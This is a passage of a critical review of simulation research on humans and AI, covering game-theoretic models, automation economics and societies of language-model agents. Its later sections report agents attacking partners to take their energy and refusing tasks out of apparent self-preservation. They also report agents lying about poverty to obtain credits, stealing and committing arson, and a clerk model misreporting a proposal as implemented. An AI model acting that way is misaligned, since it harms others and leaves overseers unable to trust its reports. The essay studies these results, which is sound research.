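Contributing gives a payoff of 0.8 in every row. Machines that copy the player matter only because they remove the 1.2 he could otherwise get by free-riding.

The simulations came out accordingly. Compulsory contributions raised the total amount of cooperation, simply because the machines cooperated, but left the humans' behaviour unchanged. When players controlled the machines, they evolved to make the machines contribute while keeping their own money. Only mimicry lowered the value of $r$ at which humans began to cooperate. If a fraction $\rho$ of the $k$ neighbours copies the player, a decision to contribute adds $1+\rho k$ units to the pool, and the player gets back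 $r(1+\rho k)/(k+1)$ for a cost of 1. Contributing therefore pays when

$$r \ge \frac{k+1}{\rho k+1}$$

With four neighbours, the threshold falls from 5 when none are machines to 2.5 when a quarter are, 1.67 when half are and 1 when all are.

Compulsory contributors act like Samaritans, but they had no effect in this model, whereas Samaritans had a large effect in Booker and colleagues' model at low $\beta$. This is probably because nobody can copy the compulsory contributors. Mimics resemble the discriminatory machines, and both work by changing which strategy has the best payoff. The case for conditional help is therefore stronger, at least among people who respond to payoffs. Unconditional help depends on people imitating machines without much regard to success.

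The result for mimicry is weakened by the fact that only one "central" player's score counts in each game, and the machines copy that player. Two people in a real group may make different choices, and a machine cannot copy both. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that the mimics observe players without error, that the model has no social network and that people act on emotions and norms as well as payoffs.

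The machines' earnings also have no effect in the model. In the first row of the table, a free-riding human earns 1.2 and each machine earns 0.2. If somebody owned the machines, that person would bear the cost of their contributions and would probably want to reprogram them.

### Adopters and non-adopters

Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2022), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, deal with this by treating AI as something people acquire. The conflict in their model is between people who use an AI system and those who don't. Two individuals meet and each chooses one of four actions. The program draws a new payoff table for every meeting, which on average gives the pair a small combined gain. Adopters' AI systems receive the true table, while non-adopters see it with random errors. The maximum error varies by person from 5 to 10 units in either direction, whereas the true payoffs lie between −3 and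 4.2. This handicap is severe, but the researchers report that milder ones gave the same qualitative results.

The simulations compare four kinds of AI. One looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither side would gain by changing alone. Non-adopters do the same with their faulty payoff tables. A *selfish* system predicts what a non-adopter will do and chooses the most profitable reply. A *utilitarian* system maximises the two sides' joint payoff. A *human-conscious* system tracks what its human opponents have earned and what they would have earned against another human. If they are no worse off, it looks for actions that bring its owner a gain. Otherwise, it looks for actions that bring the opponent a gain. In both cases, it chooses the one with the highest joint payoff.

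An individual's fitness is the sum of its payoffs from meeting all 500 members of the population once. People copy those with higher fitness according to the formula above, with $\beta=0.1$, but can adopt an AI system only if their own fitness exceeds its price of 37. When all four kinds competed, averaged over 20 runs, 54% of the population ended up with selfish AI and 46% with none. The adopters' average fitness was 370 and the non-adopters' was −104, compared with 149 in a society without AI. Averaged over everybody, this comes to about 152, so the AI systems created almost no wealth and mainly moved it to their owners. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.17 to about 0.88. (Because many people have negative fitness, the coefficient no longer has an upper limit of 1, and the two averages are easier to interpret.)

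The researchers also examined each kind of AI separately:

| Only AI available | Adopters at equilibrium | Non-adopters' fitness | Adopters' fitness | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 60% | 38 | 229 | 0.38 |
| Selfish | 25% | 31 | 510 | 0.70 |
| Human-conscious | 40% | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 149 | none | 0.17 |

If everybody used utilitarian AI, the average would be 378, but people abandon it because it often acts against its owner. With selfish AI, early adopters become rich at the others' expense, and the others then can't afford to follow. Human-conscious AI is the only kind that leaves both groups better off than in a society without AI. It loses to selfish AI when people can choose freely, so Fernandes and colleagues conclude that it would need outside regulation. Their model has no regulator, so they did not test any regulation.

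They also removed the price of AI. Everyone then adopted it, mostly the selfish kind, and inequality fell to about 0.14. But average fitness was 150, practically the same as with no AI, because the profit from selfish systems had depended on some people not having them.

Equal access didn't guarantee equal gains either. In a separate calculation, members of two groups cooperated within their own group and defected against the other, and everyone received an AI system that reduced errors by the same proportion. If both groups had previously made errors equally often, members of a group with 80% of the population gained almost twice as much as members of the minority, because they met more people who cooperated with them.

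Fernandes and colleagues assume that an AI system pursues exactly the goals it was given. In their model, only people hold power, and some of them obtain it through machines. The model would need a separate payoff for an AI system that served neither its owner nor the opponent.

### Changing the game and letting machines evolve

Later studies have extended these models to other games. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) study societies in which people help those with a good reputation. Someone who refuses to help a cheat in such a society may look like a cheat, and Pires and Santos argue that artificial agents can ease this well-known problem. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) studies fairness rather than cooperation. Fairness matters for unequal power because a society can divide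 the proceeds very unfairly even when everyone cooperates.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, propose treating AI as a population that evolves together with humans. They list thirteen evolutionary game models and examine three: repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, contests between aggressive and peaceful strategies (the Hawk-Dove game), and wars of attrition, in which the side that holds out longer wins. They think these models may help predict the equilibrium that humans and AI will reach, but call for empirical validation and for other frameworks.

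Coevolution would remove the fixed strategies that give machines a hidden advantage in the earlier models, but the modeller would then have to specify what makes a machine's strategy spread. Animals inherit behaviour and people imitate it, whereas companies retrain or replace AI systems in response to sales, tests and law. A model of machine evolution therefore probably needs companies among its actors, because without them the modeller has to define a machine's fitness arbitrarily.

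### A conclusion about humans from a model of machines

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) draws a much larger conclusion from a rule-based model. The simulation contains cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", who amplify cooperation. It tracks twelve measures as resources, population density and stress change. Cooperation persisted only when resource availability was at least 6 on the model's own scale. Consensus was strong at densities below 0.4, and the population fragmented above 0.8. The alignment metric discussed in the previous section stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions.

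In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, his post about the work, Monasterio Astobiza infers that there is less room for human agency as artificial agents get better at alignment and optimisation. He connects this to the "obsolescence regime" described by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which AI systems gradually displace human judgement.

However, all four types are artificial agents, and neither the article's abstract nor the post mentions an actor that represents a human. The simulation therefore cannot show humans losing anything, and the previous section's measure of human influence, $I_H$, is undefined here because there are no human wishes to change.

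The support for the conclusion comes from outside the simulation. Monasterio Astobiza points to language models that screen job applicants by fixed criteria and so leave recruiters less room for judgement. He calls his simulation a "structural analogue" of such cases. The hiring example may well be sound, but if so, it supports a claim about hiring on its own, and its resemblance to the simulation adds no evidence.

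He also reports a trade-off between alignment and diversity. If alignment means that behaviours converge, more alignment is almost the same thing as less diversity, and a simulation could hardly have found otherwise. The metric also barely changed between conditions, so it is hard to see how the runs could show what happens as alignment grows.

The two accounts differ on the size of the simulation. The abstract gives 157,097 iterations, while the post describes a population of 157,000 agents over "thousands of iterations". The abstract is more reliable because it belongs to the published article and gives an exact figure. The post probably applies the rounded number to agents by mistake. Even so, 157,097 iterations could be one long run or thousands of short ones, which would be very different amounts of evidence.

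Monasterio Astobiza's conclusion is less cautious than his main caveat. He writes in the abstract that the patterns arise from agents following rules and don't amount to "sophisticated decision-making" or real understanding, and he warns against attributing intelligence to such systems. Yet his post begins by asking what happens when machines make better decisions than people, which the model cannot test. The model supports the claim that, under its rules, its four types of agents keep cooperating only if resources are plentiful enough. To support any claim about human agency, it would need at least one human type with wishes of its own and a decision that both humans and machines could try to influence.

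## Simulated economies in which machines replace labour

Economic simulations represent humans as households that want to consume and must pay for it out of wages, savings or transfers. The machines are usually capital, so what they earn goes to the firm's owners.

Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100, pays 60 in wages and distributes the other 40 to its shareholders. After replacing some of its workers with machines, it pays 40 in wages and distributes 60. The machines receive none of this income, so the conflict is between people who live on wages and people who live on profits, and its outcome depends on who owns the shares. If the original workers owned all of them, they would still receive 100 in total.

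### Accounts that have to balance

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) follows the shares through a whole economy. Its model has 2,000 households, one representative firm, a state and a foreign owner. The model is stock-flow consistent, in the tradition of the economists Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as a deposit or a shareholding, and a flow is a payment during a period, such as a wage or a tax. Every payment must be someone's receipt, and every deposit someone's debt. Deposits and the matching debts therefore cancel out across the economy, and the sectors' combined wealth equals the capital stock, meaning machines and other equipment.

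Balanced accounting is useful when machines produce most of the output, because the program has to credit every unit of it to somebody. But it doesn't make the behaviour realistic. In one experiment the state promises everyone an income while taxing too little, and its debt grows to about 420 times annual output. Every payment in that run has a recipient, though no real lender would have kept lending for so long.

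Automation in the model is the share of tasks that capital performs. Wossnig raises it from 50% to about 95% along a fixed curve, regardless of wages or taxes. The production function, which gives output from labour and capital, determines how much labour earns. The depreciation rates are annual, so each period is a year and a run of 600 periods covers six centuries. The main results describe the end of the run.

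### Unequal returns and the wealth tax

Households earn different returns on their savings, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. These differences fade slowly. A 5-point advantage shrinks to about 2.2 points, on average, after ten years, so lucky households pull ahead for a long time. No household eventually owns everything, because newcomers with little wealth replace 2% of households each period and wage earners keep buying shares.

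With no government, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1% of households own about 24% of the wealth. These figures depend heavily on the spread of returns: a standard deviation of 3 points gives a Gini of 0.44, and 7 points gives 0.75. The households also start with a Gini of about 0.6, so 0.63 does not measure how much automation has added to inequality.

An annual wealth tax of 1% lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.19, and a 2% tax lowers it to about 0.15. A 30% income tax that funds a universal basic income leaves it at 0.58. Wossnig concludes that taxes on stocks of wealth reduce inequality and taxes on flows of income don't, at least under his assumptions.

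In the model, owners avoid some of the wealth tax by hiding part of their wealth from the tax office, and some also move wealth abroad. Hiding has little effect at these rates. The taxable base is $(1-\tau)^{0.75}$ of the true one, where $\tau$ is the tax rate, so a 2% tax shrinks it by only 1.5%. Capital flight is larger, with about 7.6% of household wealth offshore at a 5% tax. Including that offshore wealth in its owners' holdings changes the Gini coefficient by no more than 0.01.

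The Gini of 0.15 means that households are nearly equal, but it leaves out the state, which ends up owning a majority of the capital stock. The state builds this holding by collecting part of the wealth tax in shares, at book value and without disturbing any market. Whether ordinary people have become more powerful then depends on who controls the state, and the model has no politics. Shares in the model pay dividends but give nobody a say over wages, prices or laws.

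### One unit of licence income

The second half of the study separates robots from AI. Robots work alongside routine workers, and AI computing equipment alongside cognitive workers. Competition drives down the return on both kinds of hardware. The AI model is harder to copy, so its foreign owner can charge more than the service costs to provide. Wossnig sets this surplus, the rent, at a quarter of the value added by the cognitive part of the economy, or about 13% of national output. The rent leaves the country as a licence fee.

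Take one unit of that fee, in the basic version where nobody taxes it and the foreign owner reinvests all of it:

| Step | Firm's trading account | Firm's investment account | Foreign owner | Households and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays the licence fee | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Foreign owner buys new shares | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Firm buys a machine from its own production | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
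| Cash left over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row and column sums to zero, but the country now has one more unit of machinery, and the foreign owner holds the share in it. The state collects no corporate tax because the fee counts as a cost. Households and the state have lost no cash, but they now own a smaller fraction of the capital, and next year's dividends go to the new shareholder.

(The table of flows printed in the paper has no line for the licence fee. Its investment line also fails to add up to zero, because it leaves out the sale of the machine. Wossnig reports that the program itself passes its accounting checks.)

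Each of the other cases changes one step. If residents owned the AI, they would receive the unit as capital income, spend about 0.35 of it and save the rest. With a 30% tax on outgoing fees, the foreign owner could buy only 0.7 of a share. If the owner took half the fee home as goods, it would buy half a share, and the country would get only half a machine.

These purchases recur every period, so as old machines wear out, an owner that buys two of every three new shares ends up with about two thirds of the capital, whatever it held at the start. In an earlier experiment without the rent, the foreign owner's share of the capital fell from 60% to less than 5% after about 170 periods because residents and the state bought the new shares. With the rent and no tax, its share settles near 70%.

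### Owning AI and importing it

Wossnig compares several taxes in a country that imports its AI. He averages each figure over periods 250 to 600, except for foreign ownership, which he measures at the end.

| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI, % of output | Foreign share of capital | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% | 0.540 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% | 0.535 |
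| 30% tax on outgoing fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% | 0.506 |

The robot tax is easy to collect but falls on hardware that earns little, while the levy and the tax on fees fall on the rent. In the basic version, the location of the AI company's servers makes no difference. But when the company can book the fee in a low-tax country, a combination of taxes that would have raised 7.6% of output raises 5.3%, and foreign ownership ends at 48% instead of 34%.

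If residents own the AI, capital ownership no longer drifts abroad, and the wealth Gini is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 under foreign ownership. The importing country looks more equal under foreign ownership mainly because its statistics leave out the owner who collects the rent, who lives elsewhere. A government that tracked only domestic inequality could therefore mistake the loss of its capital stock for a modest success. The country where the owners live can use a wealth tax, but the importer has to tax the rent where it arises. The importer could also encourage free competing models. If competition eliminated the rent entirely, foreign ownership would fall to almost nothing, but so would revenue from the rent tax.

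Chance barely affects the 70% figure, but the model's assumptions can change it greatly. Wossnig's overview gives 10 to 12 random seeds (separate sets of random draws) for all results, though the comparison above used five. In a check with 16 seeds, the foreign share moved by about 0.2 percentage points. If the foreign owner takes the whole rent home in goods, its share of the capital falls from 70% to zero, while national output ends up at 70% to 75% of its former level. If the rent grows as AI does more of the work, foreign ownership can exceed 95%.

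Wossnig acknowledges that he never estimated the rent from data and that the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote. The other limitations he lists are the imposed path of automation, the single firm, the absence of banks and housing, and households that follow the same rules whatever the government does. Foreign governments in the model do not retaliate against the levy, although the United States has threatened tariffs over similar taxes. He trusts the ranking of the taxes and treats every magnitude as illustrative. That seems right for the ranking by revenue, which follows almost directly from the accounts because a tax cannot collect income outside its base.

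### If the machines owned something

The foreign owner is much like an artificial agent that owns capital. It does no work in the country, and in the basic version it buys no consumer goods there and spends all its income on more capital. One could rename its column "artificial agents" without changing the entries, and the program would then describe an economy in which machines own 70% of the capital.

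The interpretation would change a good deal, however, because a foreign company pays dividends to people who will eventually want to spend them. If the owner is an artificial agent, the income may never reach a human. The agent might spend it on electricity, chips and land, and could outbid humans for what they need, as in the earlier example of the 100 plots. Wossnig's economy has only one good, so it cannot show this competition.

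The modeller would also have to reconsider what breaks up fortunes. Replacing 2% of households each period makes sense for people because they die, but an artificial agent could keep its shares indefinitely or divide them among copies of itself. A tax on residents' wealth assumes that the agent has a place of residence, and a ban on machine ownership would pass the income to a human but would not specify which one. These rules are not hard to program, but modellers have little evidence for choosing among them, since nobody has observed how much of its income a property-owning machine would save.

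The shares also leave out political power, which is where Pabo (2025) starts in *Cognitive Scaffolds for a Human Future*. He divides society into 34 groups, among them venture capitalists, skilled workers, regulators, robots and AI-based agents, and works out how each would act if it mainly pursued its own interests. For instance, investors speed up AI development, which makes the regulators' work harder. He expects AI to increase competition and wealth inequality and to put democratic government under severe strain.

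Pabo calls this an agent-based model, but he does not run it on a computer. He thinks society is too complex to treat formally, and he uses his own expectations of what each group will do where other modellers use calibration data. The result is a list of hypotheses, one of which would be worth adding to an economic simulation. He argues that people will often use AI in contests such as high-speed trading, where those with more computing power take money from others without any gain to society. A stock-flow-consistent model could represent this as a payment from one group to another with no increase in output.

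### Income that nobody spends

Wossnig assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can. Income that owners don't spend goes into new machines, so replacing workers cannot cause a recession. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, drops this assumption. His model has equations for the whole economy and no individual actors. The central one describes how labour's share of income, $s_L$, changes over time:

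$$\frac{ds_L}{dt} = -D - \beta\pi + \rho$$

Here $D$ is the direct replacement of workers by AI, $\pi$ is the shortfall in demand as a fraction of the demand firms expected, and $\rho$ is the creation of new tasks for people. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly firms respond to this shortfall by automating further. This creates a feedback loop in which replaced workers buy less, and firms miss their sales targets and cut costs by replacing more workers.

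The loop works because workers spend more of their income than owners do. Chen assumes that households consume 85% of labour income and 15% of capital income. With labour's share at 56%, consumption is 54.2% of output. If that share falls to 46%, consumption falls to 47.2%. He cites empirical work that puts the capital figure at 30% to 40%, but keeps 15% to make the test harsher. With Wossnig's figure of 35%, consumption would fall by 5 percentage points of output instead of 7.

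The two models differ on what happens to the unspent income. In Wossnig's economy it funds new machines, while in Chen's it can leave goods unsold. Which outcome is more plausible depends on whether firms would keep investing as their customers got poorer. AI companies might do so for some years if they expected large future profits, but a firm that sells furniture to office workers seems less likely to.

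Chen sets the starting values with US data, mainly from the Federal Reserve's economic database and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When AI capability grows by 5% a year, labour's share declines slowly. At 20% a year, consumption is 5% to 12% lower after ten years without government help. He also draws 2,000 random combinations of settings. In the median draw, new tasks absorb the displaced workers, but about 14% of the draws end with demand more than 30% short. He compares this figure to the chance of a major financial crisis in a decade, but it is a share of the combinations he sampled, and it would be a probability only if the sampled ranges reflected how likely each setting is.

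The paper also gives a formula for the growth rate above which the loop becomes explosive. With the paper's calibrated values and no new tasks, this threshold is about 44% a year, and new tasks would raise it. Yet Chen presents a 40% scenario as an example of the explosive case. The short proof in the main text also has a sign problem, because taken literally it implies that stronger displacement makes the economy more stable. The formula therefore can't be used to tell where the loop becomes explosive. These problems don't undermine the simpler point that shifting income from people who spend it to people who don't can weaken demand.

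### Workers who choose their response

A model of aggregate income cannot represent one clerk retraining while another gives up. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Chinese workers over five one-year rounds. Most of their ages, occupations and wages come from official Chinese statistics. Each round, a language model chooses an action for each worker. An employed worker can stay put, change occupation, learn AI skills or leave work. Fixed rules then adjust the worker's wage. Successful training raises it by 21%, failed training cuts it by 5%, and staying in a job highly exposed to AI cuts it by 25%.

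In the main run, the average wage of the top tenth rises from 5.27 to 7.66 times that of the bottom tenth. Hu and colleagues attribute the widening to AI. However, they also ran the simulation 30 times with the AI shocks on and off, and with workers who chose at random:

| Who decides | Ratio with AI shocks | Ratio without |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Random choice | 5.68 | 5.77 |

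If 5.27 is the starting point, more than half of the widening occurs without any AI shock. With random choices, AI makes no clear difference. The effect of AI in this simulation comes from how the language model responds to a leading prompt, in which workers in highly exposed jobs are told that people around them keep losing their jobs and that they themselves feel anxious every day. The choice of language model also matters more than AI does. Three other models gave ratios between 8.78 and 9.82 in the main experiment.

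The training rule also contributes. The factor of 1.21 comes from an estimate of how much more people with AI skills earn than others. That estimate measures a single wage gap, but workers in the simulation can earn the premium repeatedly, and 1,000 workers made 1,673 successful upgrades. A worker who succeeded every year would multiply their wage by 2.6. The ratio still rose when the researchers removed the premium, so the training rule cannot be the whole explanation.

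They also tested a training subsidy of 3,000 yuan for workers earning less than 80,000. It narrowed the wage ratio somewhat from the third year on but didn't clearly lower the Gini coefficient. The program records the subsidy as a government cost but doesn't add it to anyone's income, so the subsidy works mainly by changing the language model's input before each decision. The model of the economy contains no firms or vacancies, so workers can move into better occupations without being hired. The simulation adds individual choice to the study of automation but leaves out employers' power over workers.

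### What the labour market has shown

Chen is the only one of the four who compares his mechanism with employment records. Across 22 broad occupational groups in the United States, he finds no significant relationship between exposure to AI and the change in employment from 2019 to 2023. The estimate is an increase of 2.2 percentage points per unit of his exposure score, with a standard error of 4.2, so the data are compatible with a sizeable loss or a larger gain.

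Each additional unit of exposure is associated with 6.5 points less wage growth over the four years. But the same occupations had already lagged by 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the remaining 2.7 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chen reads the pattern as consistent with AI holding down wages before it reduces employment. It is equally consistent with an older trend unrelated to language models, and 22 data points are too few to tell which explanation is right.

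The period is also a poor test because it includes the pandemic and ends only about a year after the release of ChatGPT, too early to capture any effects of more capable systems. In 2026, Wossnig still called the evidence mixed on whether displacement is visible in the economy as a whole, although large companies such as Amazon and Meta have announced layoffs alongside record AI spending. It is unclear from such announcements whether AI took over the work or the company needed the money for data centres.

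The simulated job losses are mostly assumptions about the future. In Hu and colleagues' main run, routine jobs fall from 276 to 100 in five years and highly exposed ones from 180 to 1. Chen's US data show no change close to that size, though they cover a different country and period. In Wossnig's model, unemployment settles between 10% and 20% in one case and approaches half the workforce in another. The difference comes from how many new tasks appear and what fraction of displaced workers he counts as jobless. He calls that fraction the least well supported number in the model.

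Chen says he would regard his prediction about the jobs and pay of workers in exposed occupations as false if those workers see faster wage growth or lower unemployment than comparable workers through 2028.

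## Societies of language-model agents

Hu and colleagues' simulated workers made one choice a year. In most societies of language-model agents, the model chooses for every actor in every round and receives its earlier choices as memories. The simulations below differ in how that cycle works and in how much of the society the model controls.

### One turn of one agent

Masumori and Ikegami print a complete decision from their Sugarscape-style study. The agent, Agent0, is 20 steps old and has 343 units of energy. Its turn proceeds as follows:

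1. The program lists what the agent can observe, as coordinates relative to its own square. There are ten energy sources and four other agents, one of them its offspring.
2. The program retrieves the agent's memory, which consists of its own notes from the last three steps.
3. It combines both with a fixed text that states the rules and asks for a summary, thoughts and a completed form. One of the rules is that each energy source gives 50 units.
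4. The language model replies. It describes the surroundings as rich in resources and chooses to stay where it is, without sharing or attacking.
5. The program reads the word "stay" on the form. The only other permitted entries in that field are reproduction and a move in one of four directions.
6. The program updates the world. Staying costs 1 unit and sending a message costs another, so Agent0 has 341 left if no other agent intervenes.
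7. The note that the model wrote for itself enters the memory, and the oldest note drops out.

In the notation used earlier, the list of coordinates is $o_i$, and the energy and the notes are part of $x_i$. The model's replies are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different actions.

Agent0 stands still with 500 units of food in sight. Its two latest notes begin with the same four sentences, and both describe its current position as good, which may be part of the reason it stays.

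An agent's performance also depends on the form of its observations. In Masumori and Ikegami's tests with a single agent, every model gathered two to three times as much energy when given coordinates as when given a map drawn in text characters. A modeller who had used only the map might have mistaken the models' trouble reading it for poor strategy.

The cycle goes back to the 25-agent village of Park and colleagues (2023). Their agents stored experiences in ordinary language, rated their importance, retrieved the relevant ones and drew more general conclusions from them to guide their plans. The aim was believable behaviour over a few simulated days. Many later studies use a plain log instead. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), agents earn energy by answering exam questions, and each has a record of its last ten rounds. When the researchers removed this record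 in the competitive version, the agents kept taking the same risks because they had no memory of failure, and hard questions rose from 38% to 57% of attempts.

### Dividing decisions between the model and the rules

A modeller can use a language model for nearly every decision or for only a few. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses one for only a few. It simulates the market for AI systems, in which companies compete for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a system can do. It examines whether scores guide consumers better when the benchmark's owner keeps secret the questions and how much each skill counts towards the score.

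Language models play a regulator, four kinds of investor and the strategy teams of six AI companies. Each month, a company's model divides its budget between research, safety and product. Fixed rules calculate the companies' new true capabilities, which no actor can see, and their test scores. The rules also generate accidents and press coverage, determine which company each of 51 consumer groups buys from, and update the companies' beliefs about what the tests reward.

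This division lets the researchers replace the language models with simple planning rules while leaving everything else unchanged. They ran each condition 50 times with rules alone and 10 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each run lasted 40 rounds. They study the gap between a product's test score and the satisfaction it gives the consumers whose needs best match the test.

Secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 tests and widened it on three. It can widen the gap when the secret test weights skills differently. For example, a hypothetical product scores 0.8 in reasoning and 0.6 in medical knowledge, and doctors' satisfaction with it is 0.60. On a public test that gives knowledge 70% of the weight, its total is 0.66, so the gap is 0.06. If the secret version weights both skills equally, the total rises to 0.70 and the gap to 0.10, although the product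 is no better for doctors.

When planning rules replaced the language models, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests. Both versions use the same scoring formula, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the rule-only runs, the formula accounted for 93% to 96% of the change. The language models therefore contribute little to this finding, and the hand-set weights deserve scrutiny first. The simulation was still necessary because applying the formula to the companies' starting capabilities gives the wrong direction on three tests. The choice of planner does matter for market concentration, where a small comparison gave opposite signs with the two kinds. The simulation cannot show which kind is closer to a real company.

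At the other extreme, language models also handle part of the administration in the towns of *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). One model acts as town clerk and carries out the proposals that residents pass. In one town, the records listed a proposal for a new resident called Lux as implemented, and the surviving residents spent several days preparing a welcome, but Lux never appeared. A fixed rule would have created the resident or returned an error, so researchers who let a model run the environment have to check that its reports match the database.

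### Two starving agents

Masumori and Ikegami's most striking result comes from trials with only two agents, which stand next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that kills the other takes its energy.

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
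| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper doesn't report the number of trials, but all its percentages are multiples of one sixth, and its standard deviations also fit six trials per cell. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five under the normal prompt and in one when an extra sentence called it a player in a simulation game. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance. Attack rates of zero are also weak evidence that a model rarely attacks, because a model that attacked in 30% of such situations would still have a 12% chance of never doing so in six trials.

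In Masumori and Ikegami's table, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. These results don't support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, each complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, with or without the poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. However, an agent may also refuse because it expects to die before reaching the treasure and so fail the task anyway. Testing a poison that kills the agent only after it delivers the treasure would separate the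 two explanations.

The study's explanation for the behaviour is that the models learned to reason about survival from human writing. The prompt did not tell the agents to survive, but it did mention death and offer killing as an option. The study shows that some models will kill in a described famine without being instructed to, but this is not enough evidence to call the behaviour an instinct.

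### When thinking costs energy

The Energy Society puts larger and smaller models in the same world. Its five agents pay for every token they generate, a token being a word or piece of a word. The cost of a reply is

$$C = 0.015 \times T \times S^{0.5}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $S$ the size of the model in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. A reply of 1,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 30 units and a model of size 9 45 units. Correct answers earn 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. An agent with no energy is inactive until another agent donates some.

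Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's. They ran six versions of the world under each objective, with five runs of up to 30 rounds each, or 60 runs in all. In the basic version, the results were:

| Model | Rounds active, own energy | Rounds active, group energy | Energy earned per unit spent, group energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 0.71 |
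| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.36 |

The larger models ran out of energy mainly because they wrote more. Dividing the energy each model used by the energy deducted per token gives about 10,000 tokens a round for the largest model and 3,500 to 4,700 for the three small ones. When the researchers removed the extra deduction for model size, no agent ran out of energy. But this change also halved the deduction per token for the small models and cut it by two thirds for the largest, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of charging larger models more.

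Both larger models come from the Qwen family, so the effects of size are hard to separate from those of model family. Even these models are small by current standards. In the fairest comparison, Qwen3.5-9B used about twice as many tokens as Qwen3.5-4B. A more capable agent can have less power than a less capable one if the simulation penalizes it enough for using its ability.

No agent in the basic version donated energy when told to maximise its own. Under the group objective, Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate, almost all donations went to the two larger models, and some donors ran out of energy themselves. Hansen and colleagues describe this as cooperation turning into self-sacrifice. Donating was also a poor way to pursue the goal, because the larger models earned back less than half of what they spent, so reviving them tended to reduce the group's energy. The group objective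 would look successful if judged by donations alone, although every agent spent more than it earned.

The agents rarely harmed each other directly. In one version, they could spoil a job for 10 units, and only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all. However, sabotage used up the agent's turn, so it could not earn anything that round. In the starving pairs, an attack was the only way to gain energy. The difference between the two studies may come from these incentives as much as from the models.

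### Emergence AI's five towns

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI, a start-up, built much more elaborate towns. Each has ten residents, more than 40 places and over 120 possible actions, and was due to run for 15 days. Residents need credits to restore their energy, and they earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on the grants. They can also steal. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth had two residents running on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini.

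The survival and crime figures below come from Emergence AI's own online report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The last column comes from the paper, whose researchers compared residents' pleas of poverty with the credit records.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
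| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |

The paper gives 237 crimes for the mixed town instead of 352 and doesn't explain the difference. It also reports 28 arsons by a resident called Flora in one part of the text and 56 in another. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight.

The headline of Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, calls Claude the safest and puts Grok's crimes next to its extinction. Anyone who infers that crime killed the town should look at the other rows. The Gemini town had far more crime and lost nobody, while the GPT-5-mini town had almost none and died out because its residents failed to do what survival required. "Safest" also depends on the measure. The Claude residents broke none of the rules against violence, theft and arson, but they made the most confirmed false pleas for credits. (One lie told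 to five neighbours counts as five, which inflates the figure.)

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" and published one representative run. It says the numbers varied between runs, but the general character of each town stayed the same. Neither the report nor the paper gives the number of runs.

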